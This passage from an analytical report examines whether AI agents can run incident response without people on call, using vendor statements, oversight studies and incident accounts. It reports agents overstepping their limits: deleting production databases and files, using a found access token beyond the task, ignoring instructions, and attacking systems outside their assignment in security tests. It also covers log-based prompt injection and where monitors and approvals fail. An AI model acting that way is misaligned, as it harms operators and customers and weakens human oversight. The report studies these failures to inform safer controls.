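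Many companies appear to share Krafton's caution. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that many firms still have people monitor their agents and approve each action. He was talking about agents in general, and he thinks this limits their usefulness. He sells agents and would like customers to supervise them less, so he has little reason to exaggerate how common supervision is. PagerDuty, whose software pages on-call engineers, also expects people to stay involved. In ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, one of its vice presidents describes incident response as a collaboration between agents and humans.

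The large cloud companies' products now allow more autonomy than many customers seem to use. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent either proposes a fix or resolves the incident autonomously, depending on the mode the customer selects. AWS has made its Ops Agent, the successor to its DevOps Agent, generally available. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* describes it as able to help investigate and resolve issues, which could mean anything from advice to independent action. Sales figures for these products would therefore be poor evidence of unattended coverage, because two companies could buy the same agent and only one might let it restart systems without approval.

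Microsoft and Google also differ on which incidents to automate first. Microsoft's *PagerDuty Incident Indexing* lists an autonomous response in its ready-made plan for the most critical incidents but not for less severe ones, whereas Google's AI Operator acts alone only on minor incidents. Delays do more damage in critical incidents, but so do wrong actions. Microsoft's "autonomous response" may also not be fully autonomous if the customer has chosen the mode in which the agent only proposes fixes. Google's order seems safer until an operator knows how often its agent is wrong.

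Microsoft says the agent gives customers a count of the incidents it resolved and those resolved by people. An operator who also recorded which incidents came back, and which ones the agent should have escalated, could estimate both rates that determine downtime.

Surveys could show how common each arrangement is, but many cover other questions. PagerDuty's research found that 77% of executives plan to invest more in resilience over the next year, which shows demand for better incident response but not whether they would let an agent act alone. More relevant data from the research firm Omdia, cited by TechTarget, shows that measures of AI quality such as hallucination rates were still underdeveloped in the organisations it surveyed. If companies do not measure how often their agents are wrong, a survey of them could not establish whether agents are ready to work alone, even if they answered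 honestly.

### Beyond cloud services

Some of these reports come from companies outside the technology industry, but they mostly concern those companies' computer systems. The accounts from RV Tech and Delta Air Lines, for example, don't involve agents that repair cars or dispatch aircraft. RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, uses Devin to collect vehicle logs and sort customers' fault reports, and engineers review the analysis. Delta runs its AI agents under human supervision, with a switch that can cut one off within seconds.

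Getswish, which runs Sweden's payment app Swish, shows how much some organisations can improve their incident response before they need an agent. In 2021, the press reported an outage of the app before the contractor that managed its systems knew about it. Getswish then rebuilt its monitoring and incident procedures. In late 2024, its own engineers detected another serious incident, which made the national news, and resolved it within five hours. Jonas Cronholm-Lundin, its head of platform, says that well-kept procedures and postmortems would also be excellent material for an agent.

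The work of security operations centres is probably the closest to Primary On-call's, since their analysts also sort through many alerts to find the few that matter. However, an undetected intruder may stay for months, while someone will usually notice a broken website by morning. Attackers can also study which alerts an agent tends to close and imitate them. The agent's accuracy on past alerts would then be a weaker guide to its future accuracy than it is for ordinary software faults.

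An assistant that gathers evidence looks promising in telecoms. Zhao and colleagues report that studies of network operations, like those of cloud services, find that gathering evidence is the main bottleneck. A grid operator could also use such an assistant, while the certified person at the desk would still make the decisions. The operator might not see Google's 10% and 44% reductions, because repairing a fallen line takes a crew and a vehicle however quickly the control room identifies it.

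In hospitals, an agent's power to let an alert wait needs the closest scrutiny. A hospital could let an agent leave a slow appointment system until morning, but leaving an alert from a patient's bedside monitor could be fatal. A limit on write access, which protects a cloud service from a bad repair, would not protect that patient, because the agent can let an alert wait without changing any system.

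Any of these organisations could begin with a trial like Salesforce's, in which the agent only records what it would have done. The organisation would learn most about how the agent handles the most common alerts. A grid operator might wait years for a single blackout on which to assess the agent, so it would have to test the agent on the simulated emergencies it uses to train its staff.

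## Incidents in which agents damaged systems or exceeded their authority

Companies seldom publish how often their agents are wrong. Most of what outsiders know about serious failures therefore comes from journalists, angry customers and researchers, and the best-known case is one of the most disputed.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, played a central part in it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and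 recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but this one did not.

Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and that any developer tool or manual change could have led to the same result. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the event. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

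Both sides accept that one service in one region went down, that an AI tool was involved (Amazon calls this a coincidence) and that the access controls were too loose. They disagree about the cause and, it seems, about the length. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no figure of its own. An outage of 13 hours would use up nearly 18 months of the downtime that a 99.9% target allows. In its reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything.

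The Financial Times also reported an outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon agent. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company also said this incident did not affect a customer-facing service. Both statements could be true if the incident affected an internal system.

The two explanations of the Cost Explorer interruption can both be true. The deletion required both a role broad enough to permit it and Kiro's decision to delete the environment, so changing either would have prevented it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but to show that AI made no difference, it would have to know how often people with that role do so. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no numbers.

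Kiro's plan may have been ordinary. Deleting a faulty environment and building a new one is a common repair in cloud computing, and it works well when the environment is disposable. Without Amazon's internal postmortem, outsiders can't tell whether Kiro misjudged the fault, the importance of the environment or the time needed to rebuild it.

Amazon's response matters more for unattended coverage than the argument about blame. The company introduced mandatory peer review for production access, though The Stack points out that it did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If a person has to review what an agent does, the agent is no longer unattended. Kiro also asks for authorisation by default, which requires somebody to be there to answer.

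### A deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, gives his account in ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold live data.

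The agent should not have been able to reach that volume from a staging task. Abdelwahab, who works for the database's host, Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a Railway access token on the user's computer. The token, in effect a digital key, gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

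Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. The company waited 48 hours before erasing the data when a person deleted a volume through its dashboard. But if a program sent the same request through the API, as an agent was likely to do, Railway erased the data immediately.

Recovering the production database was much harder than noticing it was gone. The deletion also appeared to have removed the backups, and Crane believed the newest usable copy was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data but later restored it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

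Three controls were missing: a token limited to staging, a delay before permanent deletion, and a backup that PocketOS knew it could reach. Crane had written safety rules for the agent, but they were only instructions, which the agent was able to ignore. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding company Replit's platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

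The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for a person to stop it, but people later recovered the data. Crane kept pressing Railway, and Railway's staff found data that both parties had thought lost. An agent working alone might have opened a support ticket, but it could just as easily have accepted the first answer and started rebuilding from the three-month-old copy.

### 48,218 files and an honest agent

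Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, whereas a person stops and asks for help. Railway has an interest in drawing attention to the agent's behaviour. A case from September 2026 went differently, but its only source is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. It is therefore weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the customer and the host both published accounts.

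According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock options and told it to work only on copies. Ten went well, but the last required the agent to rebuild a test copy containing 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The existing script could not refresh the copy, so the agent wrote a clean-up script. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* explains that this script protected the junctions but not the folders beneath them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live.

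The agent noticed what it had done and told the developer to stop and read its message. In the terms of the downtime formula, it recognised its failure and escalated. Reporting the failure did little to shorten the outage, because the script had also destroyed the stored history that could have restored the files, and the developer had no remote backup. The agent also had permission to delete the live files, although its instructions were to leave them alone.

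### Which failures scripts share

Automation without a language model can also delete something that is still in use. Engadget notes that a bug in AWS's automation software caused its much larger outage in October 2025. In that outage, a program with permission to remove old DNS plans for DynamoDB deleted one that the live service was using, and engineers had to restore the records by hand. The program lacked a check, at the moment of deletion, that nothing still depended on the plan.

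Conventional automation can also repeat a harmful action. A flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Pilots tried to counter it before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, cites the 737 MAX in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* as an example of how unexpected behaviour in a complex control system contributes to the worst failures. Hochstein sees putting an agent on call as another way of automating control.

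AWS could find the timing flaw, switch the program off worldwide and correct the code, but PocketOS has no code it can correct to stop an agent from deleting a volume the next time credentials fail to match. It can only remove the agent's ability to delete volumes. A script also uses the access its author gave it, while the PocketOS agent searched for a token and the agent in the September case wrote a new tool when the existing one did not work. That resourcefulness is the main reason to prefer an agent to a script, but it led to the damage in both cases.

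### Actions outside the authorised scope

In more extreme cases, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an OpenAI model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. Hochstein concludes from OpenAI's public talk about its incident that agents can pursue a goal in ways their operators would never have expected from a colleague. The delay in discovery is at least as worrying for unattended agents. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, had already disclosed the intrusion by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The tests involved hacking tasks, and in some the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers get, so an agent whose job is to restart servers may be much less likely to behave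 like this. But an operations agent already holds credentials for a live system, so it can do real damage as soon as it exceeds its task.

### Sorting the failures

The table groups the failures by mechanism, though most serious cases involve more than one. At PocketOS, for example, the agent chose a repair that did not fit the problem, used access that the task did not require and destroyed data.

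| Failure | What happens | Example | In conventional automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blames the wrong cause or gives advice that does not fit | Amazon's retail website, March 2026 | Yes, when an alert triggers the wrong script |
| Destructive repair | The remedy removes data or takes down a service | Cost Explorer, as the Financial Times describes it | Yes, as with DynamoDB |
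| Excess authority | The agent uses access that its task does not need | PocketOS | Partly, since scripts rarely look for more access |
| Silent failure | The work stops or goes wrong and nothing reports it | The fruit-fly camera that lost 51 hours of pictures | Yes |
| Repeated action | The system keeps applying a remedy that does not work | No clear case in production | Yes, as on the 737 MAX |
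| Misleading text | The agent follows instructions planted in logs or tickets | Tests only | Rarely, and usually through a bug that engineers can fix |

An agent without write access can still do harm by giving a wrong diagnosis. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that in one of the four, a person acted on inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, but said publicly that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have (Fortune, 2026). An experienced engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, but an agent acting alone would not have that check unless somebody had marked the page.

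The downtime formula leaves out destructive repairs. A 30-hour outage like the one at PocketOS would cancel the time saved by 36 repairs, each 50 minutes faster than an engineer's, even before counting any lost data.

Hochstein expects the next serious incident to come from an agent that meets a fault it cannot handle and makes it worse by repeatedly trying to fix it. The people who step in would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, and might have to counteract the agent while it kept acting. This is a prediction, but the experiments contain milder versions, such as the agent in SRE-Marathon that made three useless changes before it tried the right one. Hochstein also predicts that more capable models will be harder to understand. Newer models generally succeed more often in repair tests, but their failures could still be more surprising. With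 nobody on call, people would not take over until morning, after the agent had made hours of further changes.

Hostile text is a risk because operations agents have to read material that outsiders can influence. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, found that models differ widely in how often misleading text in cloud logs leads them to run harmful commands, and that some also ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which planted telemetry led operations agents to damage the systems they managed. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it stopped the attacks in these tests. Nobody appears to have documented a production outage caused by such an attack. Text can also mislead an agent without any attacker, as the outdated wiki at Amazon did.

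This risk varies by sector. An agent in a power control room would read mostly numbers from sensors, which leave little room for hidden instructions, though an attacker could still falsify the readings. An agent in an emergency call centre would depend almost entirely on what the public said or typed. An agent in a hospital would read notes written by many people, some of which would be out of date.

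Even if destructive repairs turn out to be very rare, they are also a much stronger objection to unattended coverage where nobody can undo the damage. The objection is therefore stronger for a hospital, which cannot take back a wrong dose, than for Railway, which could restore a deleted database.

### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

It is tempting to count these incidents and work out how dangerous agents are. The number of public reports, R, depends on three things:

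R = N × f × q

Public records show how many cases of serious damage by agents have become public. Calculating how often agents do such damage also requires the number of tasks they have carried out and the share of damaging cases that become public, both of which are largely unknown. Suppose that agents have carried out ten million tasks and that 100 damaging cases are public. If one damaging case in ten becomes public, agents do serious damage in one task in 10,000. If only one in a thousand becomes public, they do serious damage in one task in 100.

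The largest collections have this problem too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public repositories of cases that caused harm or drew controversy. The researchers found candidates partly by searching for the names of 98 agent products, so they could easily have missed an operations agent that a company built for itself and never named in public.

Kumar and colleagues examined 487 records. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. In 92 records, an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. They are clear that this 95% rate cannot be generalized to all such failures, because harmless failures rarely become public and companies seldom report the controls that worked.

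The same records are weak evidence that requiring human approval prevents harm. Among language models and similar systems that took an action themselves, real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for systems that ask for approval. But almost all the records for approval-based systems describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was hurt, and only two come from real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for how each case became public, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 41% for approval-based ones. Even the adjusted figures are weak, because they depend heavily on those few real cases.

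The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the Cost Explorer interruption cautiously and includes Amazon's denial. But its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, so a researcher who counted incidents by cause would count this disputed case as caused by AI.

Some kinds of failure also get more publicity than others. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions a postponed premiere and "hundreds of days" of lost work. A story like this spreads quickly, but an agent that wrongly closes an alert and leaves a service slow until morning will probably never make the news. Yet the calculations suggest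 that such silent failures could account for most of an unattended agent's downtime. Companies may also prefer not to disclose failures. The Cost Explorer case became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, and Fortune reports that someone removed a reference to AI from an internal Amazon document before the meeting about the retail outages.

Voluntary aviation safety reports have had this limit for decades. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which collects the reports, warns that they cannot show how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common. The reports are still valuable because a single one can show that a failure is possible.

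Incident reports can also reveal gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. All of those tests involve an attacker, so none would have caught an agent that, like the one at PocketOS, did damage without outside prompting. An operator could turn that incident into a test by leaving a fake production token on a staging machine, breaking the staging credentials and watching what the agent does. Repeating the test many times, with variations, would give a failure rate, but only for that trap and that version of the agent. A hospital or grid operator could run a similar test in a simulator by giving the agent access to a control it has no reason to use.

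## Human supervision, escalation and fallback

Nearly all the companies that have put agents on call keep engineers available as backup. The downtime calculations assumed that such an engineer restores service within 60 minutes, even after months of nights without a call. Psychologists had reasons to doubt such an assumption long before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

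In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, then leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, with less practice than before.

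Bainbridge cites experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An engineer therefore can't usefully watch an agent through a quiet eight-hour night, so most of the monitoring has to rely on alarms. Requiring the engineer to keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

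Taking over is slow because an operator needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act sooner must rely on minimal information. In the worked example for a 99.99% target, the whole incident lasts 17 minutes, so an engineer could still be working out the system's state when time ran out.

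Skills also fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the novice, and will usually have to take over when something unusual is wrong. Some operators at one automated plant seem to have understood this, and switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present.

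These problems affect sectors differently. Grid operators and emergency dispatchers are awake at their desks, so they are more exposed to declining vigilance. On-call cloud engineers and hospital doctors are often asleep and have to take over without recent knowledge of the situation.

### People who supervise AI agents

Recent studies of people supervising AI agents mostly support Bainbridge, although they use programming and web tasks rather than outages. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

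Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. In operations, the equivalent would be an agent that reports a repair while the dashboards look healthy. An engineer's confidence in that repair would be very little evidence that it was good.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if one correct result is enough to make reviewers less careful, people reviewing an operations agent that is usually right will seldom be alert.

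Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that checks whether each command is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

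Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests in their real work. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users let through. Still, reviewers who rarely see a dangerous request have little reason to stay alert.

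The study also suggests that human review catches little that a good automated check misses. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six (5%) of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. Testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

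Showing people more of the agent's work has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

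Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a problem for Google's approach of showing engineers AI Operator's reasoning as it works. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped such reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

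*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. On-call engineers know their systems far better than the studies' participants knew their tasks. That knowledge should help the engineers, but they also work under pressure, sometimes with very little sleep, and none of the studies reproduced these conditions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from earlier research: extended use of AI weakens the abilities supervision requires. Its proposed remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and deliberately slowing them down at important decisions. Rotation should help with fatigue during a busy shift, but it could make lack of practice worse because each person on a larger rota handles fewer incidents.

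### Performance after waking at night

People think less well just after waking, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013), in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, tested 11 people in a laboratory before bed and for four hours after they woke in the morning. Their alertness, attention, working memory and simple addition were worse immediately after waking.

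According to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, sleep inertia typically passes in 15 to 30 minutes, but some studies find that it lasts up to two hours. It is worse after waking at night or from deep sleep. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* places the worst time at about 3 to 5 a.m. for people with ordinary sleeping hours. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an experiment closer to on-call work, in which junior officers woke to a simulated crisis early in the morning. They made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group.

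An engineer who meets Google's five-minute response target may therefore start work before they can think clearly. In the 17-minute example, the ten minutes for mitigation would fall almost entirely within the usual period of sleep inertia. This partly supports using agents, which perform no worse at 4 a.m. But an agent that resolves the easy incidents will wake people only for the hard ones, which require the clearest thinking.

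The agent's handover could also mislead a sleepy engineer through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion one receives, which here could be the agent's theory of the cause. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that waking people at night did not make anchoring worse, so the risk may be about the same at 4 a.m. as at noon. It can still be serious. Palcuie finds that newcomers to his team are immediately swayed when Claude mistakes a lost cache for a shortage of servers.

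### Whether the fallback needs manual skills

Palcuie says he has not resolved what he calls the learning problem. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback that works, the engineer who approved it may have learned nothing. Senior responders are good at the job because they have been through many incidents. Junior engineers would lose the easy incidents they now practise on, and could be badly prepared for the first large one that the model cannot fix.

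He also worries about motivation. Google kept its rotas small so that engineers tired of being paged would spend the rest of their time removing the causes. If an agent takes the pages, engineers lose that incentive.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, calling it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work cannot keep up with the systems' growth. Organisations are aiming for up to four times as much new code with AI. Google wants its engineers to define the agents' limits, check the data used to evaluate them and govern their behaviour.

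But Google's design still depends on the older skills. At L3, people handle new kinds of incidents that take several steps to resolve. Human experts also verify the answers Google uses to test its agents. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which action fixed it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. If engineers accepted these suggestions out of habit, mistakes would enter the test answers and the agents could look better than they are. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983. The people monitoring the new automated plants were former manual operators, and later generations would not have their experience.

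A result from Dissanayake and colleagues slightly supports Palcuie. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programming skill therefore seems to help people supervise programming more than experience with agents does. But the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it could not show whether skills fade.

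A large company could settle much of the dispute by experiment. It could randomly assign teams to work without an agent, with an agent that responds first, or with such an agent plus regular manual practice. Every quarter, all the teams would handle simulated incidents with the agent switched off. If the standard deviation of their repair times equalled the average, the company would need about 250 drills in each group, or five for each of 50 engineers, to reliably detect a 25% slowdown. It would need somewhat more drills if the same engineers tended to be slow every time.

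If the teams with an agent responded more slowly and practice prevented this, the company would have good reason to pay for practice. Google's position would look much stronger if those teams stayed just as fast, or if the limits they designed prevented more downtime than their slower responses caused. The company should report results for recruits separately, because they don't have the skills that existing staff might lose and may never acquire them.

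### One action through Google's controls

Google's controls reduce reliance on a reviewer staying alert. For example, AI Operator might propose draining a cell where errors are rising, which would send its traffic to other cells.

The agent makes the request under its own identity, separate from any engineer's. The record then shows that an agent acted, and other systems can reserve certain actions for people. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent also receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. It can request a drain but cannot run its own script to perform one. In an example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before the classifier stopped it.

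Google's control system then turns the request into an exact plan and performs a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. To assess the risk, the system confirms that the drain relates to an open incident, that no conflicting action is under way, and that the other cells have room for the traffic. It also considers current software releases, the remaining error budget and the time of day. If the risk is too high, the request drops to L2 and needs an engineer's approval.

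Rate limits apply during the drain, and Google's policy is that no tool an agent uses should be able to take down production by itself. Afterwards, the control system checks whether the drain succeeded, and AI Operator checks whether the alert has cleared. Engineers can press the Red Button at any point to pause actions in progress, and it can also block new ones or withdraw L3 permission from every agent.

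| Control | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | An agent acts with an engineer's broad access | A harmful action that the agent is allowed to take |
| Least privilege | An agent that needs to move traffic tries to delete a database | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
| Dry run | The wrong cell, or a much larger change than intended | Effects that appear only under real traffic |
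| Risk check | A drain at a regional peak | A safe action that does nothing about the fault |
| Human approval | A mistake that someone with local knowledge can recognise | A plausible mistake that a tired reviewer accepts |
| Limits during execution | A loop that drains one cell after another | A single wrong drain |
| Verification | A drain that fails or leaves the alert active | Damage that the alert does not measure |
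| Emergency stop | Agents that keep making harmful changes | Damage done before anyone presses the button |

Verification can miss damage caused by a rollback. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when many changes go out in quick succession, returning to an earlier version may also remove a security fix. The alert would still clear, and the agent would record a success. The PocketOS case is the clearest example of the limits of an emergency stop, because the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

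All eight controls apply to actions, so they do nothing about an agent that dismisses a real alert. Catching that mistake requires monitoring outside the agent.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent do more of the checking itself. After each step, the agent compares the result with rules written in plain language, undoes any harm and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. AIR detected over 90% of incidents and repaired over 95% in tests on coding, computer-use and robot-like agents, but none of the tests involved operations. The agent that made the mistake also judges the result, so the check could fail to correct a false belief about the system. After responding to an incident, AIR ends the original task, which is sensible for an office assistant but would leave an outage unresolved if nobody was on call.

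These controls carry over best where operators can predict an action's effects. A grid operator can simulate a switching operation before carrying it out, much as Google does with a dry run. A hospital can check a dose against a patient's records, but it cannot test the dose on that patient without giving it.

### Approval before an action or notice afterwards

Having people approve every action gives them the most control in principle, but it may be the least effective arrangement in practice. Take the service with 20 incidents a year, all at night. Agents in Fu and colleagues' trials took an average of 68 steps per incident. Suppose that four of those steps change the system, and that an engineer needs five minutes to reach the keyboard and 30 seconds for each approval. Suppose also that a quarter of incidents involve one change that the risk check blocks without approval.

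| Arrangement | Average delay per incident | Approvals a year | Night calls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 39 minutes | 1,360 | 20 |
| Approve every change | 7 minutes | 80 | 20 |
| Approve only risky changes | 1.4 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Notify people afterwards | None | None | None |

If the engineer had to approve every step, they would get more than 50 requests in a single incident. At that point, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands. Approving only the changes is much quicker, and the company could avoid most of the delay by paging the engineer while the agent investigates. But the engineer would still wake up 20 times a year, as often as without an agent.

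Suppose one change in 100 is dangerous, so that the agent proposes 0.8 dangerous changes a year. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about two every three years, and a check as good as the classifier about one every 11 years. Both miss rates come from programming work and may be quite different for repairs to live systems, which is one reason for an operator to measure them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

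A classifier also blocks some legitimate actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* doesn't report how often this happens, though the rate would matter a great deal at night. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If nobody is on call, an agent under the same rule has to stop. In the example, leaving the five risky changes until the day shift could cause about 2,400 minutes of downtime a year, over four times what a 99.9% target allows.

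Asking people for approval less often may also get them to pay more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because of taste rather than mistakes, but they are evidently reading them. An operator could therefore ask the engineer to approve one repair plan instead of four commands. The control system would have to hold the agent to that plan, because the agent might otherwise depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly relied on a plan to predict what the agent would do.

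Another option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain. A sandbox suits investigation better than repair, because an agent has to reach the live service to restore it.

Notifying people after an agent acts works only if they can still undo the action in the morning. It would be reasonable for adding a server or rolling back a recent release, as long as somebody reads the notices.

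### What must work when the agent does not

An agent that has stopped cannot report that it has stopped, so a separate heartbeat monitor should page a person when the agent's regular signals stop arriving. The monitor has to run on different computers from the agent, with different credentials, and should not depend on the agent's model.

Suppose the agent sends a signal every minute and 1% of signals get lost at random. Paging someone after one missed signal would cause over 5,000 false pages a year. Waiting for two in a row would cut this to about 52, and waiting for three to about one every two years. Lost signals tend to come in groups, so the real number would be higher. Three minutes is still a short wait compared with an outage that lasts until morning.

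A simple background program might keep signaling that the agent is working even when its model is unavailable. The agent should therefore send the signal only after completing a small task with its usual model and tools, such as reading a known value from the monitoring system. This shows that the agent can work, but not that its diagnoses are right. A separate monitor also has to test the service as customers use it and page someone if it stays broken.

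Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm system fails and suggests "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Regular tests are a simpler solution for the paging route. If the route develops a hidden fault about once a year and someone sends a test page each month, the approximation used earlier for safety valves gives a 4% chance that the route is broken when needed. A weekly test reduces this to 1%, and a daily one to about 0.14%. The test page has to reach the engineer's phone and get a reply.

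The paging route must not depend on anything that the service or the agent depends on, as the DynamoDB outage shows, because it also disrupted AWS's call-centre product. An operator could use a paging company that runs on a different cloud, with a second route over the ordinary phone network. A hospital or power company that expects to lose its internet connection might also need radios or staff on site.

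If the agent hasn't resolved an alert within a set time, a timer should trigger a call to an engineer. The timer has to run outside the agent and start when the alert does. The limit depends on how long the service can stay down and how long the engineer needs to wake up. A 99.9% availability target may allow a 15-minute limit, but a 99.99% target requires calling the engineer as soon as the alert starts. A limit on failed repairs is also useful because an agent that has already tried two wrong fixes may do more harm with a third.

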